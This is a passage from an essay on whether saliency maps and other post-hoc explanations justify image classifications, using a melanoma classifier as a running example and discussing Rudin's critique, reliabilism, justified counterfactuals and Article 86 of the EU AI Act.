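Maps seem most useful when they direct people to something they can check. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless board next to the one they were inspecting, so they could compare the marked component with the same component in the picture. This comparison takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the maps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as for the factory workers.

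A lay person can confirm that a map highlights a dog's body, but to judge the breed label they need to know what distinguishes the two breeds. Similar pictures did not solve this problem for the altered dog photographs either, because they often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one.

A map can also help experts less if it marks what they would have found anyway. The radiologists missed about a tenth of the lesions with or without maps. Their extra knowledge did not make them better at rejecting the classifier's wrong answers once they saw the maps.

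*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to calculate, before running a study, how much people could improve on their unaided performance if they made the best possible use of an explanation. The paper applies this method to two earlier studies of text. When people judged whether a review was positive or negative, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what they could work out for themselves, so the calculation would have predicted no benefit. People were not very good at recognising deceptive text without explanations, which left more room for improvement.

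Maps that make people more trusting will tend to raise their scores in a study where most answers are right and lower them in one where most are wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether maps help its doctors catch mistakes should therefore include many known errors of different kinds in its study. It should also report how often doctors accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, both with and without maps.

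## From explaining a decision to justifying it

User studies record how people react to maps, but they cannot show whether a map gives anyone a good reason to accept a classification, because someone can accept a right answer for a bad reason. To examine that, we can write out the steps between the map and the class and ask what supports each one.

### The steps from map to diagnosis

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a patient's skin "melanoma", a dangerous cancer, and the map marks a mole. A doctor who accepts the label because of the map relies on four premises:

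1. The map is faithful, so the mole really did count for the "melanoma" score.
2. The mole contains relevant evidence, such as an irregular border.
3. The classifier uses this evidence properly. For example, the irregular border raises the score, and a hair lying across the mole does not.
4. The evidence supports melanoma over the other classes, such as a harmless mole.

The hope that maps justify every classification adds a fifth premise, which is that the other four hold for every image.

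| Premise | What the map contributes | What else the doctor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful map | Nothing | Tests of the explainer and of this map |
| 2. Relevant evidence | Where to look | Knowledge of what melanomas look like |
| 3. Proper use | Sometimes a warning, for instance if it marks a ruler beside the mole | The classifier's scores on edited photographs |
| 4. Support for this class | Very little | Knowledge of how often such moles turn out to be melanomas |
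| 5. Every image | Nothing, because a map concerns one image | A check on each image |

The map cannot establish the first premise, because an unfaithful map may also mark the mole. A developer can test the premise by hiding the mole and running the classifier again, though the result may depend on what replaces the mole.

The third premise is harder to support. A map scores each pixel by how much it counted, but does not record which property of the pixels mattered. A classifier that responds to the mole's irregular border and one that responds to its dark colour could produce the same map. Smoothing the border in a copy of the photograph without changing the colour would help tell the two classifiers apart.

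Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth can be false. Suppose 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border, and 20 of every 1,000 moles photographed are melanomas. Then 16 melanomas and 196 harmless moles have irregular borders, so a mole with an irregular border has a 7.5% chance of being a melanoma. That chance may be a good reason to take a tissue sample, but not to tell the patient that she has cancer. The map doesn't show any of these frequencies.

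The doctor can also use the map without relying on the first and third premises. She looks at the mole because the map marks it, recognises signs of melanoma that she had overlooked, and makes the diagnosis herself. Her reason is what she sees in the mole, and it would be just as good if a nurse had pointed to the same spot. The map helped her find this justification but is not part of it, and the map need not be faithful.

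### A map for every answer, right or wrong

An explainer returns a map for any class it is given. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of a photograph of a dog, one supposed to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin points out that the maps for all classes could be identical even if the classifier were always wrong. Researchers who show only the map for the correct class therefore give a false impression of both the explainer and the classifier.

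Some explainers, such as LIME and Grad-CAM, do better than this because they can mark different regions for different classes. But both will usually still produce a "transverse flute" map for an image of a dog if asked, so the existence of a map is no evidence that the classification is right.

A map can be evidence that an answer is right, to the extent that maps of right and wrong answers differ. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and its maps mark the main object for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A map that marks the object raises the probability that the answer is right from 90% to 91%, while a map that misses it lowers the probability to 82%. With these made-up rates, a map is more useful for raising doubts than for reducing them. With a real classifier, someone would have to measure the rates on pictures whose true class is known.

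An explainer's average test score doesn't show that it justifies every classification either. If 95% of maps pass a faithfulness check, the maps for 500 of 10,000 classifications fail, and the average doesn't identify them. A hospital would have to check the map for each image and send the 500 images whose maps failed to a doctor, without the maps.

It could do this, but the check would cover only the first premise. If the classifier is right on 90% of the images, it makes 1,000 mistakes. At most 500 of these have a map that failed the check, so at least 500 have a map that passed.

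Rudin draws a stronger conclusion from a similar figure. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the classifier. The first conclusion seems right for anyone who wants a guarantee for each decision. However, people can use a source that is right 90% of the time if they know its error rate and can tolerate the errors, as they do with weather forecasts. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be other evidence for trusting the classifier, such as its results on thousands of earlier patients.

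### Rudin's case for readable classifiers

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin mainly recommends replacing black boxes and their separate explainers with classifiers that people can understand. She gives several arguments for this, some of which are stronger than others when applied to images.

Her best-known argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong, because if it were completely faithful to the classifier, it would equal the classifier, and nobody would need the original. This holds for explanations in her sense, which are separate models meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A map can support a much narrower claim, such as "hiding the mole lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2". That claim may be exactly true although it is far shorter than the network's calculation, so a short explanation can be true even though it is always incomplete.

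Rudin argues that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still name the wrong features. Her example is a model that predicts whether people will be arrested again after leaving prison. Such models usually depend on age and criminal history but not explicitly on race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a rule about race could summarise the model fairly accurately. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake in 2016, when it accused COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use, of racial bias. ProPublica had fitted COMPAS's scores with a linear model that included race. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

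The same mistake can happen with images. In one case, conditional Shapley values gave credit to a heron's legs, which the classifier had ignored. Explainers that edit the picture and rerun the classifier can avoid this mistake, though they create unnatural pictures. So this argument counts against some explainers more than others.

Her point about incompleteness is harder to answer. Knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user how the network uses it. This is the gap in the third premise, and a more accurate map does not close it. A separate explainer can also make faults harder to trace. If the map marks a ruler beside the mole, either the classifier relies on rulers or the explainer is wrong, and the developer has to check both.

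Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. If she is right, a patient who would prefer a right answer to a readable one doesn't need a black box. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results led to much larger gains, because it exposed problems in the data that the team could then correct.

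That evidence comes from data with meaningful features, such as the age of a cable. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, where interpretability is harder to define, but maintains that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Prototype networks have lost up to a few percentage points of accuracy. If a readable classifier is right on 92% of images and a black box on 95%, the readable one makes 300 more mistakes per 10,000 images. It would be the better choice only if the reasons it displays helped people catch more than 300 additional mistakes, and studies of prototypes and concept scores give little reason to assume they would.

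A readable classifier would still make the third premise easier to check, since part of its calculation is visible, but it wouldn't supply the fourth. A doctor who can see that a classifier multiplied its "irregular border" score by 2 still needs to know whether that weight is reasonable and how often moles with irregular borders are harmless.

### Justification by track record

Other critics of post-hoc explanations think that a classifier's results should justify its use, whether or not anyone can understand how it works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took this view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), and recommended thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise the paper's argument, a map might explain how a system reached its output, but this does not show that the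 user ought to accept the output as true. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues called the understanding that post-hoc explanations provide "ersatz" and urged regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019. Medicine often depends on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because it worked. Theories about why treatments work have often been wrong, so carefully measuring results can be a better guide than a convincing explanation. A map that seems to explain a diagnosis could also be convincing but wrong.

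Durán and Jongsma (2021) gave this position a basis in the theory of knowledge. As Oh (2024) explains in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the person can access and state the reasons for it. Externalists hold that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the person cannot explain how the process works. For example, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a bicycle in front of her, even if she knows nothing about the retina.

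Durán's version, *computational reliabilism*, lists three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- its technical robustness, which depends on how people designed, programmed and maintained it
- its place in scientific practice, including whether it applies accepted theories and what experts think of its results
- its acceptance by scientific communities

For the melanoma classifier, test results from several clinics would be evidence of the first kind, and assessments by skin specialists would be the second. Acceptance by a community seems to be weaker evidence unless it rests on the other two, because a community can adopt a poor tool that happens to be popular. Many data scientists choose explainers partly by reputation.

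One objection is that a track record is also an average. A classifier that is right 95% of the time is wrong on 500 of 10,000 images, and its accuracy does not show which. A reliabilist can accept this, because a justified belief may still be false and the track record supports only 95% confidence in each answer. If nothing else is known about the images, the track record gives a reason of the same limited strength for every image like those in the test, whereas the claim about maps is that they give a separate reason for each one.

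A more serious objection is that new images may not be "like those in the test". The X-ray classifier of Rainey and colleagues did much worse on hospital examinations than in the laboratory. Developers can respond by reporting accuracy separately for each clinic, camera and type of patient, but the groups soon become small. Suppose the classifier has been right on all 30 photographs of moles under fingernails. A classifier with a true accuracy of only 90% would get all 30 right about 4% of the time, so 30 successes cannot establish an accuracy much above 90%. For a rare kind of mole, there may be no track record at all.

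Doctors also have to decide what to do when they disagree with the classifier. Hatherley and colleagues report the "reconciliation problem" from Krishnan (2020), which is that a doctor cannot rationally resolve such a disagreement without access to the reasoning behind the output. A reliabilist could compare how often the doctor and the classifier have each been right in past disagreements. That is a rational method, but it requires records of many such cases. A faithful map could sometimes help more quickly by showing that the classifier responded to a different mole from the one the doctor was worried about.

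Rudin raises a related difficulty about information the model never received. COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and many may not know this. Likewise, a doctor may know that a mole has doubled in size since spring, which a single photograph cannot show. She cannot determine from the classifier's track record or a map how much this should change the score.

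Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that although reliability can justify believing a diagnosis, it does not by itself justify acting on it. Two patients with the same diagnosis may reasonably choose different treatments, depending on their age, other illnesses and what they want.

### Maps as partial evidence

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations against their critics, though they accept that these explanations are not a complete solution. They object to the assumption, which they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the opacity of medical AI is one problem with one solution.

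| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A post-hoc explanation only approximates the system's reasoning. | Human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. Scientific models can also give understanding although they are literally false. |
| It gives no real understanding of the system. | It can help people predict how the output changes with the input, which is a kind of causal understanding. |
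| It does not justify the output. | It can be one piece of evidence for a doctor's decision, alongside information about the system's design and reliability. |
| It encourages people to rely on the system too much. | So do human explanations, and designers can reduce the risk, for instance by making doctors give their own opinion first or wait 30 seconds. |

The comparison with human experts shows that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the process behind a decision. But it gives weaker support for maps, because a colleague who suspects melanoma can name the irregular border, say whether a smoother one would change her mind, and admit that she is unsure, while a map provides none of this information. People also believe an experienced colleague largely because she has been right before, which supports the case for relying on track records.

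To support their claim about understanding, Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. That experiment used tabular data. For images, the theorems about SHAP and integrated gradients mean that readers cannot safely make such predictions from the maps these methods produce without knowing more about the classifier. The understanding may be real in some cases, but this has to be tested.

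The reply about partial evidence is the most promising. Hatherley and colleagues take the idea of an *institutional explanation* from Theunissen and Browning (2022). It covers why users should trust the company and its engineers, what the company and engineers did to avoid bias, and how they worked with users. Users can combine it with a map and facts about the training data, the system's reliability and its known weaknesses.

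For example, a doctor might know that the melanoma classifier was right on 94% of recent photographs from her clinic, and that its developers found it sometimes reacts to rulers. If her patient's photograph contains a ruler, but a map from a well-tested explainer marks only the mole and the score stays the same when she crops the ruler out, she has addressed a specific reason for doubt. Most of her justification still comes from the 94%, and the crop is better evidence than the map because it tests the classifier directly. If nobody had known about the rulers, a map that marked one could have led her to run that test, though maps have often failed to reveal signals that nobody suspected.

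A good justification need not match the real reason for a decision, as with the grebe's red eyes. Hatherley and colleagues, citing Babic and colleagues, note that such a justification is a poor guide to later decisions. In their example, a manager rejects an improvement because it would affect his own role, but says there is no budget for it. That may be true, but he would still reject the improvement if money became available.

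A classifier could be in the same position. Suppose it labels a photograph "melanoma" because there is a ruler in it, while an unfaithful map highlights the mole, which really is a melanoma. The doctor examines the mole and has a good reason to accept the diagnosis. But the next patient's photograph may show a ruler beside a harmless mole, and the doctor would be wrong to expect the classifier to distinguish that mole from a melanoma.

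Oh defends post-hoc explanations for a different purpose, scientific discovery. Understanding a model differs from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and Oh argues that an approximate explanation can help with the second if researchers acknowledge its limits and test the results. Suppose maps from a classifier that predicts whether melanomas will spread keep marking the skin around the melanoma. Researchers could hypothesize that something in this skin matters, and test this on samples from new patients. If the samples support the hypothesis, they justify the conclusion whether or not the maps were accurate.

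Oh draws here on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real world. In her view, people can learn from a model without understanding its inner workings if other evidence connects it to the real world.

The argument does not transfer easily to a single classification. Scientists can discard a hypothesis that fails, but a patient may have to decide about treatment before anyone can test the suggestion. If there is time for a test, such as a biopsy, its result becomes the reason for the diagnosis instead of the map. The map could still help justify doing the biopsy, because a biopsy requires much weaker evidence than major surgery does.

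### What a "justified" counterfactual is

Researchers also use "justified" in a technical sense that has little to do with whether a decision is right. A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class. It shows the user what would have changed the answer. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, ask whether such an input reflects something the classifier learned from its data or only an accident of training.

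Let f be the classifier and e the counterfactual. Then e is justified if there is a training example a that f classifies correctly and a continuous path from a to e on which f always predicts the same class. In other words, one can gradually turn a into e without changing the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier's only input is the darkness of a mole, measured from 0 to 1. All its correctly classified training examples of melanoma have a darkness of 0.8 or more. It outputs "melanoma" above 0.7 but also, by accident, between 0.30 and 0.32. For a harmless mole with a darkness of 0.28, the nearest counterfactual is at 0.30. The explanation would be that a slightly darker mole would have been a melanoma. This counterfactual is unjustified because every path from 0.30 to 0.8 goes through values that the classifier classifies as harmless. A counterfactual at 0.71 would be justified because the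 output stays "melanoma" from there to 0.8.

A program cannot examine every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points in the same class, each less than a distance ε from the next. If ε is too large, the chain can jump over a gap. In this example, an ε of 0.6 would allow a single step from 0.30 to 0.8, and the accidental counterfactual would wrongly count as justified.

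To look for unjustified counterfactuals near an input, their program first finds the closest correctly classified training example of another class. It samples many points within that distance of the input and groups the ones in the other class that can be linked by short steps. It then searches farther and farther out for links between each group and a training example. If a group stops growing without reaching one, its points are unjustified.

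Across five combinations of data and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81% was for data on repeat offending, where an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual generators on the cases with the greatest risk. Depending on the generator and the data, between 63% and 100% of the results were justified. The generators did not distinguish justified results from unjustified ones, so a user would not have known which they had received.

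These experiments used small tables of data. Sampling around a photograph in the same way would be much harder, because it has tens of thousands of pixels. The definition may also be too weak for images. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to fool a classifier, satisfy the definition. If so, faint noise that changes a classification from "harmless" to "melanoma" could count as a justified counterfactual, although no doctor would consider the noise a sign of cancer.

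Even a counterfactual with a sound connection to the training data does not justify the original classification. The connection shows that the alternative class has some basis in real examples, but the classifier may still have mislabeled the original photograph.

### What Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations, not the company that built it.

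The right applies if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, apart from critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The research programme AlgoSoc takes such law to include the rights to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

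Annex III includes biometrics, education, employment and border control, so it can cover image classifiers used in those areas. Many medical classifiers are outside it. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's guide, places medical devices under Annex I, which Article 86 does not mention. A patient whose melanoma was diagnosed with such a device would therefore generally have to use other laws to seek an explanation.

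It is now less clear when the right takes effect. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act still applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

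A pixel map alone would probably not meet the requirement. Suppose a university cancels a student's exam because a camera system classified a video frame as "using a phone". A map that marks the student's left hand does not show the system's role, such as whether it made the decision alone or a member of staff watched the recording. The main elements of the decision also include the university's rules and any other evidence it considered, which are not in the image. The student may also be unable to tell what the coloured patch means.

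Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations in their current form could be appropriate under the AI Act. They argue that a developer cannot be free to invent an explanation, and that people should ideally be able to verify or contest it. They think the explanation would need more information, such as a guarantee that it also holds for similar inputs. They acknowledge that people still debate how to interpret such laws. Article 86 does not mention their mathematical standard, and a court might accept a simpler account if it was accurate and understandable.

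A map could be a useful part of that account. The university might write that the system flagged 14 seconds of video, that its score of 0.83 was above the limit of 0.7, and that an examiner watched the recording and agreed. It could also include the map and report that covering the object in the student's hand lowered the score to 0.1. This would explain the decision without proving it was right, but the student would know what to dispute and could, for example, show that the object was a calculator.
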